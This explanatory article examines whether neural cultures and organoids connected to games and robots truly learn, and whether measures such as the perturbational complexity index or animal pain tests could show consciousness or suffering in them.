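| Best-scoring 1 per cent | 39% | 53% |
| Best-scoring 10 per cent | 35% | 42% |
| Worst-scoring 1 per cent | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1 per cent, with left and right swapped in the decoder | 33% | 41% |
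| No cells | 7% | 9% |

In the best 1 per cent, the moves matched the signal more often as the rounds went on, but nearly all of the rise came in the last round. The match rate was 39 per cent in both the first and fourth rounds. Since the encoder and decoder stayed fixed, Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the tissue. They add that the no-cell control stayed almost flat. But that control is easy to beat, because even random moves would have matched the signal far more often than the control did.

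Drift in the cultures' activity, combined with the selection of runs by score, could also produce these figures. A culture's activity wanders over time whatever the feedback, towards a pattern that suits the task in some runs and away from it in others. If a researcher picks out the highest-scoring runs, most will be ones that happened to drift towards such a pattern, and they will appear to show learning. The lowest-scoring runs will mostly have drifted away from it, and will appear to get worse. The table shows both patterns. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as the cultures adapting in a way that didn't suit the task, which is also possible.

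The researchers also re-decoded the best recordings with the regions assigned to different moves. On average, the upward trend disappeared, which they take as evidence that the culture had learned this particular task. But they had selected those recordings for scoring well under the original assignment, so drift would also be expected to fit that assignment best. When they swapped only left and right, about two-thirds of the trend remained, so the cultures did not clearly learn to tell left from right. They explain that the improvement came mainly from moving forward at the right moments.

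A stronger test would fix the 12 settings in advance, run them on new cultures, and count every run. Until then, the study gives good evidence that the living cells affect the agent's performance, but weaker evidence that they learn the task.

### Doom and the software around the cells

For the best-known demonstration of 2026, Sean Cole, an independent developer, connected a CL1 to Doom in about a week. Doom is a 1993 game in which the player moves through corridors and shoots monsters. Both the programs and the cells could change in this demonstration, whereas only the cells could change in the grid study.

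A scene in Doom contains far more information than a few dozen electrodes can deliver. In the code Cole published, an artificial neural network therefore uses information about the game to set the rate and strength of the pulses. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard machine-learning method, adjusts this network to increase the score. Another set of adjustable weights turns the culture's spikes into moves, so the software on both sides of the neurons can learn.

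To address the objection that the software could be playing by itself, Cole replaced the culture's spikes with random ones, and then with none, and the system stopped learning in both cases. This suggests that the software needed the culture, but it doesn't show that the cells learned. The software could need the culture's real spikes to learn which pulses make it fire in useful ways, even if the culture stayed exactly as it was.

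Two further tests would help separate the software's contribution from the cells'. In one, the developer stops all changes to the software halfway through training and sees whether the score keeps rising. In the other, he connects the trained software to a culture that has never played. If the new culture plays just as well from the first minute, the skill was in the software. If it plays badly and the original culture still plays well, the software has at least become fitted to one culture, and that culture may have learned something too. Cole's two substitutions can't show how much of the learning, if any, took place in the cells.

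### Controls for a robot that avoids walls

Suppose a laboratory builds a new version of the Reading robot with feedback, giving regular pulses after the robot avoids a wall and random ones after it hits one. The robot avoids 40 per cent of the walls it approaches in the first ten minutes and 70 per cent after an hour. The laboratory claims that the neurons have learned to avoid walls. The table lists five controls, the result of each that would support the claim, and the rival explanation that result would exclude.

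| Control | What the experimenters do | Result that supports learning in the tissue | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced cells | Add a drug that blocks spikes, and leave everything else running | The robot stops avoiding walls | The electrodes are picking up their own pulses, or the programs are steering |
| Replayed or random spikes | Feed the decoder an old recording from the same culture, or random spikes at the same average rate | The robot avoids far fewer than 70 per cent | Any lively activity would do, for example because a robot that turns often hits few walls |
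| Scrambled feedback | Deliver the same pulses, but at times taken from another robot's run | No improvement over the hour | Stimulation of any kind makes the culture more responsive |
| Frozen decoder | Fix the decoder, and the encoder too, before the first run | The robot still improves | The software did the learning |
| Simple circuit | Replace the culture with a circuit that always answers a pulse in the same way | The circuit does not improve | A fixed pathway, along with the robot's movements around the pen, could produce the rise |

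Silencing the cells with a drug is in one respect a better control than the empty chip in the Pong experiment. Living tissue changes how current spreads through a dish, so an electrode might pick up a pulse differently when cells are present. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops the cells from spiking but leaves the tissue in place. The experimenters can then wash it out and check whether the robot's skill returns.

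Random spikes are a less convincing control than a recording, because real neurons fire in bursts. A decoder might respond well to bursts of any kind, and only the recording would reveal this. Zhou and colleagues used both controls.

Scrambled feedback is the hardest of the five to get right, and neither the Pong study nor the grid study included it. Each control culture has to receive a copy of the pulses sent to a partner culture, so that both get exactly the same pulses but only the partner's depend on what its own robot did. *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (Ash Robbins and colleagues, 2026) came close, using organoids that had to keep a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The organoids did much better when an algorithm chose the training pulses based on past performance than when the pulses were random or absent. The algorithm was itself learning which pulses worked, so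 the frozen-program control is even more important in that experiment.

The simple circuit also shows how difficult the task is. In the original Reading experiment the circuit outperformed the culture, so wall avoidance alone was evidence only of a working connection. The claim in the new experiment is that the culture improves, and a fixed circuit can't improve by changing itself. If the circuit's score rises anyway, perhaps because the robot settles into an open part of the pen, the experimenters will have to subtract that rise from the culture's.

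The laboratory would also need to repeat all this with many cultures, choose its electrodes and pulse settings before the runs that count, and hide each run's condition from whoever scores it. An especially informative further test would be to reverse the decoder after an hour, so that the activity that used to turn the robot away from the wall now turns it towards the wall. A culture that learns from feedback should do badly at first and then recover. Drift would give no reason to expect recovery, since the culture's activity would have to change in the direction that the feedback now favours. The improvement Warwick noticed in his robot would need controls like these before anyone could attribute it to learning.

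### Why learning is not evidence of feeling

If the robot passed every control, the laboratory could reasonably say that the tissue had learned to avoid walls, but not that hitting a wall felt bad to the tissue.

A 1998 experiment on rats shows why. James Grau and colleagues cut the rats' spinal cords so that the part controlling the hind legs had no connection with the brain. They then shocked a hind leg whenever it hung down. Over time, the rats held that leg up for longer and so received fewer shocks. Each rat had a partner that received the same shocks regardless of its own leg's position, and the partners did not learn. The isolated spinal cord therefore passed the scrambled-feedback control, though hardly anyone thinks that a severed spinal cord feels anything.

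Rouleau and Levin cite experiments on learning in slime moulds and even in networks of molecules. They take this as a reason to consider minds in unexpected places, but it can equally be a reason to doubt that simple learning requires a mind. The deep Q-network in the grid study also learned, and it could be run with all of these controls. If systems without feelings often learn, then a culture would be about as likely to learn without sentience as with it. By Bayes's rule, seeing it learn would then barely change the odds that it is sentient.

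Some kinds of learning may be better evidence. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that consciousness evolved along with unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, link events separated in time, build new associations on earlier ones, and change its response when something good becomes bad. No experiment described here shows a culture doing all of this. A culture that did would be a more serious candidate for consciousness on their theory, though the theory rests on evidence from animals with brains and bodies. But engineers can also program artificial networks to learn in these ways, so a culture's success would be stronger evidence than a program's only if there were a further reason to think that living cells matter.

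## What recordings from the tissue could show

Researchers can study a neural culture without considering what the robot does. Electrodes record the cells' activity before a decoder turns it into movement, so researchers can't mistake the decoder's contribution for the cells'. Because the cells are neurons, researchers can also compare their activity with that of human brains, which we know are conscious at some times and apparently not at others.

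Researchers can compare cultured neurons with a brain more directly than they can compare an electronic controller with one. Cultured neurons fire the same kind of spikes as neurons in a brain, exchange the same chemical signals and respond to many of the same drugs. A researcher can find a measure that separates waking people from anaesthetised ones, then try it on rats, slices of cortex and finally a culture, to see how it changes as more of the brain is missing. Nobody can get from a brain to a computer chip in similarly small steps.

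A useful measure has to track consciousness and not just the health of the neurons, since neurons can be healthy in tissue that presumably isn't conscious, such as a severed spinal cord. The best-tested candidate comes from hospital research on patients who can't respond.

### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors usually check whether brain-injured patients are conscious by asking them to move or by watching how they react. A patient who is awake but paralysed can fail this check. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, therefore proposed a test that needs no response from the patient, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They started from the idea that the parts of a conscious brain affect one another but don't all do the same thing. The test, which researchers nickname "zap and zip", has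 five steps:

1. **Stimulate.** A magnetic coil held against the head sets off a brief electric current in a patch of cortex.
2. **Record.** Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response for about 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the results, which removes activity unrelated to the pulse.
3. **Mark the significant responses.** A program estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It writes a 1 for each place and moment at which activity clearly exceeded its level before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else.
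4. **Compress.** A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, from the same family as those that make ZIP files, counts how many new patterns it needs to describe the grid of 1s and 0s.
5. **Normalise.** The researchers divide this count by the count they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s.

Written as a formula, in a form equivalent to the one in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), the index is

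**PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)**

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy of the entries. If p is the share of 1s, then H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the entries are 1s. A long random sequence has a PCI of about 1.

A small invented example shows what the compression does. Four electrodes, A to D, record for eight moments after a pulse.

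| Electrode | Repetitive response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| C | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| D | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 |

Every electrode is active for four of the eight moments in both grids, so counting the activity wouldn't distinguish the grids. The algorithm reads each grid one moment at a time, from electrode A down to D, producing a string of 32 digits. It then divides the string into pieces, extending each piece for as long as it repeats earlier digits and ending it with the first digit that breaks the repetition.

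- The repetitive string splits into 3 pieces: a single 1, then fifteen more 1s and a 0, then the remaining fifteen 0s.
- The varied string splits into 6 pieces: 1, 0, 001, 10001101, 011010111 and 1000110001.

Here L is 32, log₂L is 5 and H is 1, so the repetitive response has a PCI of 3 × 5 / 32 = 0.47 and the varied one 6 × 5 / 32 = 0.94. The formula overestimates PCI for such short strings, so only the difference between the two values is meaningful.

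Real brains show the same contrast. Casali and colleagues describe one volunteer whose PCI was 0.51 when awake. During deep sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief response near the coil and a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a large wave over much of the cortex, but all the areas responded alike, and the PCI was only 0.23.

### How well the index works in people

Casali's team tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with severe brain injuries.

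| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep without rapid eye movements | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake, with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (inconsistent signs of awareness) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
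| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

One volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. This matters for tissue in a dish because a dreamer is conscious while taking in little from the outside world and hardly moving.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues then tested 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off on the index separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.31. The conscious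 states included ketamine anaesthesia, under which people don't respond but often have vivid dreams.

Casarotto's team chose the cut-off to fit these 150 people, which partly explains the perfect result. But the cut-off also worked on people outside that group, identifying 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients in the same study and 11 of 12 in Sinitsyn's.

### From rats to slices to cultures

The index also works in rats. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021) reports that PCI fell sharply when rats with electrodes in their brains went from waking to general anaesthesia.

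Researchers had already adapted the index to slices of cortex, which keep the layers and many of the local connections of the brain they came from. In one version, described in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* (2021), an electrode stimulates the deep layers about every ten seconds, and the researchers count only responses that stay above the threshold for more than 50 milliseconds. Although a slice can't be awake, certain chemicals can shift its activity from a slow, sleep-like pattern to one more like that of a waking cortex.

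In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) studied nine cultures of separated rat neurons on 60-channel arrays, much like the Reading robot's culture. The cells fired together in slow bursts that resembled the slow waves of deep sleep. The team recorded this activity and delivered 120 pulses at each of two electrodes. They then repeated the measurements after adding the drug carbachol, which imitates acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that help keep a brain awake.

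The drug made the cultures' spontaneous activity look more like that of a waking brain. The slow waves shrank, the bursts broke up, and a measure of the complexity of the spontaneous activity rose by about 130 per cent. But PCI, which measures the complexity of the response to a pulse, rose by only 22 per cent. One culture looked like an outlier, and without it the rise was 11 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Colombi and colleagues compare the rise in PCI with rises of about 80 per cent in slices and 100 per cent in people going from deep sleep to waking.

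Colombi's team suspect that the drug mainly made single neurons fire more irregularly. Irregular firing makes spontaneous activity harder to compress, as static on a television is harder to compress than a film, but it doesn't make a pulse travel through the network in a more complex way. They think that may require the right architecture, with strong local connections and feedback loops. The comparison with slices gives this idea limited support. Slices contain the same kinds of cell in something closer to their natural arrangement, but the slices and cultures came from different experiments, and there were only nine cultures. The team also suggest that a mixture of drugs might imitate waking better than carbachol alone.

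In one of Colombi and colleagues' cultures, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35, which would count as a sign of consciousness in a patient. They warn that values from cultures can't be compared with human ones because the techniques and scales differ. The human index uses currents mapped across the whole cortex, while theirs uses spikes counted near 60 electrodes in a dish. The drug also raised PCI in this outlier without making the pattern more complex. It reduced the number of significant responses, which lowered H, and dividing by a smaller H gave a higher PCI.

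### Organoids and premature babies

In 2018, the philosopher Andrea Lavazza and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, who helped develop PCI, suggested using it to look for consciousness in brain organoids. But the best-known recordings from organoids are of spontaneous activity.

In *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network Development* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues recorded from cortical organoids every week for about ten months. The organoids became steadily more active and began to produce nested waves, in which a slow rhythm controls the strength of a faster one. Drugs that blocked the brain's main excitatory or inhibitory signals disrupted these waves, which suggests both kinds of neuron helped produce them.

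To judge how mature the organoids' activity was, the team compared it with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, from 39 babies born prematurely. They trained a program to estimate a baby's age from features of the EEG, such as how often bursts of activity occurred and how long the gaps between them lasted, then gave it the same features from the organoids. Its estimates rose with the organoids' real age, so the two kinds of activity seem to develop in similar ways.

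The program estimated age, not consciousness, although headlines about organoids with the brain waves of babies suggested more than that. Even the age estimates can be plausible for the wrong reasons, because many features change steadily with time. A program trained to guess children's ages from their heights would also give plausible ages for a young tree, because trees get taller as they age.

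Researchers also had to use features they could measure both on a baby's scalp and in a few millimetres of tissue, which ruled out most of what distinguishes a brain from an organoid, including how activity travels between distant regions. Some of the bursts probably have different causes in babies and organoids too. In 2007, Mathieu Milh and colleagues found that many bursts in premature babies follow small movements of the hands and feet, so they are partly responses to a body, which the organoid doesn't have.

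Even if an organoid's activity perfectly matched a premature baby's, we wouldn't know whether the organoid was sentient, because we don't know how much premature babies experience. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates*, describe the babies' cortical activity as strong bursts separated by relative quiet. Premature babies may be awake for as little as 2 per cent of the time, according to *Emergence of mature cortical activity in wakefulness and sleep in healthy preterm and full-term infants* (2018), so an organoid that resembled one would usually resemble a sleeping baby.

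Later recordings have been more detailed. In 2022, Tal Sharf and colleagues placed slices of organoids on chips with about 26,000 electrodes and found neurons that fired in time with slow waves in the surrounding tissue. In 2025, Tjitse van der Molen, Sharf and colleagues reported that neurons in organoids fire in repeated sequences, as neurons in the cortex of newborn mice do, although the organoids had never received sensory input. This strengthens the view that some of the brain's organisation develops without experience. Flat cultures of separated neurons didn't show these sequences, so we can't assume that a flat culture in a robot has the same activity as an organoid.

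A developing brain may later build perception on these patterns, but they don't show that anything is already perceiving. An August 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, advises readers to treat organoid activity as immature and simplified, not as equivalent to the activity of developed brain circuits.

### Anaesthetics, avalanches and integrated information

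Anaesthetics remove consciousness in people, and they can also affect cultured brain tissue. In 2005, Harald Hentschke, Cornelius Schwarz and Bernd Antkowiak found that low doses of anaesthetic gases reduced firing in the cortex of living rats and in cultured slices of rat cortex. The gases can therefore act directly on cortical tissue, without the rest of the brain.

But the result doesn't suggest that the slices were conscious before they were exposed to the gas. Experiments on rats and goats in 1993 showed that anaesthetics stop animals from moving during surgery largely by acting on the spinal cord. Ether even stops a Venus flytrap from closing. These drugs affect many kinds of cell, so the gas may have reduced the slices' activity without ending any consciousness.

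A better test would use several drugs and measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI) instead of the amount of firing. In people, PCI falls under propofol and xenon but stays high under ketamine, which often causes dreams. If the PCI of a culture or organoid followed the same pattern at similar doses, general damping of the cells would be a poor explanation for the result. The test would require tissue whose PCI was high enough before the drugs for a fall to be detectable.

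Other researchers look at how activity spreads. If each active neuron sets off fewer than one other on average, activity dies out quickly. If each sets off more than one, activity grows until it involves the whole network. At the critical point, where each sets off one other on average, bursts of every size occur. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded such bursts, which they called neuronal avalanches, in cultured and fresh slices of rat cortex. The probability of an avalanche of size s was roughly proportional to s^(−3/2), so an avalanche twice as large was about 2.8 times as rare.

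Near-critical activity may be connected with consciousness. Daniel Toker and colleagues argued in 2022 that the waking cortex stays close to a critical point and moves away from it under anaesthesia. In 2023, Forough Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues analysed recordings from DishBrain, the Pong-playing cultures, and found that the cultures were closer to criticality during the game than at rest. They also found that near-critical activity was not enough for a culture to learn without feedback about its actions.

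The result shows that structured stimulation changes the state of the network. It is weak evidence of experience, because systems that nobody considers conscious can also be critical. Models of sandpiles behave this way, for example, and the sizes of earthquakes follow a similar rule.

Integrated information would be more direct evidence for anyone who accepts Tononi's theory, but it is very hard to calculate. There are about 580 million billion (2^59 − 1) ways to divide 60 electrodes into two groups, and the electrodes detect only a small fraction of the cells. Researchers therefore have to simplify the calculation. For example, in 2021 Angus Leung and colleagues reported that integrated information in the brains of fruit flies, calculated from a few recording sites at a time, fell under anaesthesia.

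Colombi's team measured spontaneous complexity with an older measure related to integrated information. It estimates how much information groups of electrodes share, and the team sampled 100 random divisions for each of six group sizes. It rose by 130 per cent while PCI barely changed. A researcher who had recorded only the cultures' spontaneous activity might have concluded that carbachol brought them much closer to waking. This is a good reason not to rely on any substitute for integrated information that uses spontaneous activity alone.

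### Human cortex without input or output

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting most of one half of the brain. In this operation, called a hemispherotomy, they leave the disconnected cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The child goes on talking and playing using the other half. The disconnected cortex stays alive but cannot receive signals from the senses or move the body.

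In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether isolated brain tissue could have an "island of awareness", a stream of experience that neither the outside world nor the body shapes and that the subject can't express through movement. They considered isolated hemispheres, organoids and brains kept working outside the body. Dreams give the idea some support, because they show that experience can continue with little input. Wood and colleagues point out that integrated information theory allows for such islands.

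Isolated human cortex is the closest human case to neurons in a dish, and in most respects it is a much stronger candidate for consciousness. It has billions of mature neurons in their natural arrangement, and they spent years in a body before the operation. If even this tissue appears to be unconscious, a thin layer of neurons without these features seems less likely to be conscious.

Michele Colombo, Jacopo Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, published recordings from ten such children in 2025. They compared EEGs taken while the children were awake, before the operation and six months to three years after it. After the operation, slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia dominated the isolated cortex, while the connected half continued to show waking activity. The team concluded that consciousness in the isolated half was unlikely, though they couldn't rule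 it out.

This conclusion calls for caution because the isolated tissue had caused severe epilepsy and may not behave as healthy cortex would. Slow waves are also an imperfect sign of unconsciousness. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have large slow waves while awake and plainly conscious, and people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. Measuring the isolated half's PCI after a magnetic pulse would be a stronger test than recording its spontaneous activity.

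The most likely explanation for the slow waves is that the isolated cortex no longer receives the signals from the brainstem and other deep structures that keep it awake. Cultures and cortical organoids don't receive these signals either. Engineers could supply some of the missing chemicals, but when Colombi's team did this with carbachol in flat cultures, it had little effect on the response to a pulse.

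### Tests calibrated on people who can report

Researchers know that PCI works because people told them when they had been conscious. Casarotto's study included 150 people who could do this, but doctors most want the test for patients who can't. Of the study's 43 patients in a vegetative state, 9 had a high PCI. Either these nine were conscious and unable to show it, or the index was wrong about them, and no independent test could settle which.

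Sinitsyn's team found a high PCI in 4 of 11 such patients. After six months, one of the four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team didn't know how the fourth had fared. Even the one patient's improvement doesn't prove that the patient was conscious when the team measured the PCI.

The difficulty is greater for a culture. To use Bayes's rule, we need to know how likely a high PCI is in a conscious system and how likely it is in an unconscious one. Studies of people give fairly good estimates of both. We have neither estimate for cultures, because nobody knows whether any given culture is conscious.

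If consciousness simply is the kind of complex causal interaction that PCI estimates, the index should work in any tissue, but that view of consciousness is disputed. In a hospital, a doctor who rejects integrated information theory can still use PCI, because it has been right about people whose state doctors could check. A researcher who applies it to a dish has no such record and must depend much more on the theory. Seth and Bayne pointed out in a 2022 review that any test is hard to validate because many systems can't give the reports that people can, and the theories are themselves controversial.

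Bayne and a dozen colleagues, including Seth and Massimini, proposed a way forward in *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024). They suggest treating consciousness as a natural kind, something with an underlying nature that explains why its signs tend to occur together. Chemists once identified gold by its colour and weight, then discovered its atomic structure and used that to correct their earlier judgements. For consciousness, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

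1. Begin with adults who can report their experiences, and find several tests that agree about when they are conscious.
2. Apply those tests to a fairly similar group, such as unresponsive patients or infants.
3. If the tests still agree with one another, trust them more in that group. If they disagree, revise them.
4. Move on to a group that differs a little more.

This method can be applied to rats. When a rat goes under anaesthesia, it stops moving and its PCI falls, so the behavioural and physiological signs match. The method is hard to apply to tissue in a dish because most of the tests can't be used there. Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, note that there is no practical way to question an organoid or watch how it reacts to an injury. A robot body adds movements to observe, but the decoder determines what they look like.

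Researchers can still check physiological tests against one another. In brains, activity with few slow waves normally goes together with complex responses to a pulse, but in Colombi's cultures it did not. This suggests that the measures may not indicate the same thing in a culture as in a brain. An organoid would be a far more serious case if it had sleep-wake cycles and its PCI rose in the waking phase and fell with the right anaesthetics, because several signs would be changing together as they do in people.

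### What a high or a low PCI would justify

If a laboratory measured a high PCI in the culture that steers a robot, it would have to check that the electrodes hadn't recorded their own pulses, and that the index hadn't risen only because H had fallen, before drawing any conclusion. It would also have to disconnect the encoder and decoder during the test. Otherwise the culture's spikes could trigger further stimulation through the software, and part of the complexity would come from the programs.

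If the result passed these checks, it would show that the tissue can produce varied and connected responses of a kind that accompanies consciousness in people. That would be a reason to run further tests and to take the culture more seriously as a candidate for consciousness than one without such responses. The result would give a supporter of integrated information theory much more reason to change their mind than someone who thinks consciousness requires a midbrain or a living body. Even if PCI reliably detects consciousness, it measures complexity, not valence, so it couldn't show whether the tissue felt anything good or bad.

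A low value is strong evidence that a healthy adult is unconscious, because conscious people in the human studies almost always had higher values. The test can fail in more ways with tissue in a dish. The pulse may have been too weak, there may have been too few electrodes, or the complex part of the response may have been too deep in an organoid for a surface array to detect. Even in patients, a pulse aimed at damaged cortex can produce no measurable response, so Sinitsyn's team stimulated several places where possible and used the highest value.

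A low PCI would mean more if the same equipment gave a high one for comparable tissue. An experimenter could put a slice of cortex, an organoid and a flat culture on identical arrays, apply the same pulses and drugs, and calculate PCI in the same way. If only the slice responded in a complex way, the equipment couldn't be the reason for the low values from the other two. The experimenter could then say that the culture lacks a property that goes with consciousness in brains. This would show that the culture is unconscious only if consciousness needs that property in every kind of tissue.

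### Why the same test would not work on a chip

Someone could compute a PCI for an electronic controller, but they would first have to decide what to disturb and what to record. The options include the voltages in the chip's circuits and the numbers in the program it is running.

The choice of what to measure can change the result. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023) describes a computer model of a brain whose simulated PCI was typically higher in a state like waking than in one like deep sleep. The computer's processor presumably worked in much the same way in both. A computational functionalist might consider the simulated response relevant, while a supporter of integrated information theory would look only at the physical circuits. Chandaria and colleagues propose a hierarchy of descriptions that puts these on separate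 levels, computation and intrinsic causal structure, and studies of people can't show which one to measure in a machine. The problem hardly arises in a brain, because both sides would measure the neurons' physical responses.

High complexity is also easy to build into a machine. A cryptographic hash function, a short program that websites use to store passwords safely, turns any message into a string of digits that looks random. Changing one digit of the message changes about half the digits of the result, in a pattern that a compression program can't shorten. Under the index, this would count as a widespread and varied response to a small disturbance, but hardly anyone would think that the program is conscious.

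## From feeling to moral status

A high PCI in a sleeping volunteer suggests that the person is dreaming, but not whether the dream is a nightmare. Similarly, evidence that the culture in a robot was conscious would not show whether its experiences felt good or bad.

Even pain need not be unpleasant. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury, say that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it, and some laugh. The usual explanation is that partly separate brain processes produce the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness. If so, someone could find the sensation in a robot's tissue without knowing whether it was unpleasant.

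### Damage, avoidance and pain

When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings called nociceptors detect the heat, and the spinal cord starts to pull the hand away before the person feels anything. This is a damage response. Felt pain is the unpleasant experience that follows. The next day the person picks up the pan with a cloth, which is learned avoidance. In people the three normally occur together, so observers can easily take a damage response or learned avoidance as proof of felt pain.

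Avoidance reactions and pain signals can both occur without felt pain. Grau's rats, for example, learned to avoid shocks using a spinal cord isolated from the brain. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, caution that in living things very unlike mammals, an avoidance reaction may not come with the unpleasant feeling that matters morally. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) describes a chain of four organoids that Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University uses to model the route of pain signals to the brain. The bioethicist Alta Charo says the chain sounds disturbing but lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

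When the Reading robot turned at a wall, it wasn't responding to damage, because the wall didn't harm the cells. The brain has no nociceptors, which is why surgeons can operate on it while the patient is awake. A culture of cortical cells has none either, which makes pain in the culture less likely. It doesn't rule pain out, because some people develop lasting pain after a stroke damages the thalamus, with no injury anywhere else.

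### Testing animals for pain

Researchers who study pain in animals look for behaviour that is hard to explain as a reflex. In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Its eight criteria included weighing harm against reward, tending wounds and seeking pain relief. Parliament included these animals in an animal welfare law the following year.

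In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested trade-offs by giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a type of shell they liked less than a favourite type, whereas a simple reflex shouldn't depend on the quality of the shell. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar water at heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet, but accepted the heat more often as the sugar water in the unheated feeders became weaker.

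Robyn Crook studied the other two kinds of behaviour in octopuses in 2021. She injected dilute acid into one arm, and the animals tended the spot with their beaks. They later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection, and came to prefer one where she had numbed the arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Octopuses without the injury developed no such preference, so the drug seems to have attracted only animals that had something to relieve.

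An engineer could build a version of each test for a biohybrid robot.

| Test | Version for the robot | What could produce a pass without pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Put the target beyond a strip of floor where the culture receives random pulses, and vary the reward for reaching it | The two kinds of stimulation interact in the tissue, or a program does the weighing |
| Wound care | Damage a wheel that has a sensor, and see whether the robot protects it | The encoder and decoder link the sensor to a protective movement |
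| Pain relief | Let the robot drive to a spot where a pump adds a painkiller to the dish | The drug quietens the neurons, so the robot slows down and stays there |

The trade-off test is the easiest to run, but ordinary software passes it too. In the grid task, a program that just added up the points would take a route with as many as nine collisions to reach one meal if there were no better route.

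Wound care is a poor test for the robot because the part that gets damaged isn't the living tissue. If someone scratched the cell layer itself, support cells would move into the gap, but skin cells close gaps too, and this is repair without behaviour. The test is also imperfect in animals, since a frog with its brain removed can still wipe acid off its side with a hind leg.

The relief test could be more informative if the experimenter washed out the drug before checking whether the robot still went back to the spot. Only cultures that had been receiving the supposedly painful stimulation should go back. A culture that passed would have learned something fairly complicated about its own state, though the drug might instead have produced the result by stabilising the culture's activity.

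The robot also differs from an octopus in its anatomy. Several of Birch's criteria are anatomical, such as whether the animal has nociceptors, brain regions that combine information, and connections between the two. An octopus has these, so when it seeks out an anaesthetic, that behaviour adds to the anatomical evidence. The case for a flat culture would have to rest entirely on behaviour that people had partly programmed.

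### Whether random pulses could be unpleasant

The random pulses that followed a miss in Pong have attracted particular suspicion because they look like punishment, and there is some reason to worry about them. In 2007 Cyril Herry and colleagues played harmless tones to mice and people at regular or irregular intervals. The irregular tones caused longer-lasting activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and more anxious behaviour in both species. So unpredictability can be unpleasant even when the signal itself is not.

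A theory related to the one behind the Pong experiment points the same way. In 2013 Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed a definition of valence in terms of Friston's free energy, F, which roughly measures how badly a system's predictions fit its input:

**valence = −dF/dt**

Valence is positive while the fit is improving and negative while it is getting worse. If a culture makes predictions in Friston's sense, a burst of random pulses should make the fit worse, so the formula would give a negative valence.

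But the formula also gives a negative value for a weather-forecasting program when the weather turns erratic. It could describe what makes an experience unpleasant without showing which systems have experiences. Surprise can also be enjoyable, as with a joke or a magic trick. Herry's result came from animals with an amygdala, which a culture of cortical cells lacks.

Electrical pulses to the cortex seldom hurt people. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations through electrodes in the brains of 164 patients with epilepsy, and only 1.4 per cent caused pain. Those clustered in and near the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. This is mild reassurance that pulses to neurons in a dish don't cause pain, but it doesn't cover other unpleasant feelings such as dread.

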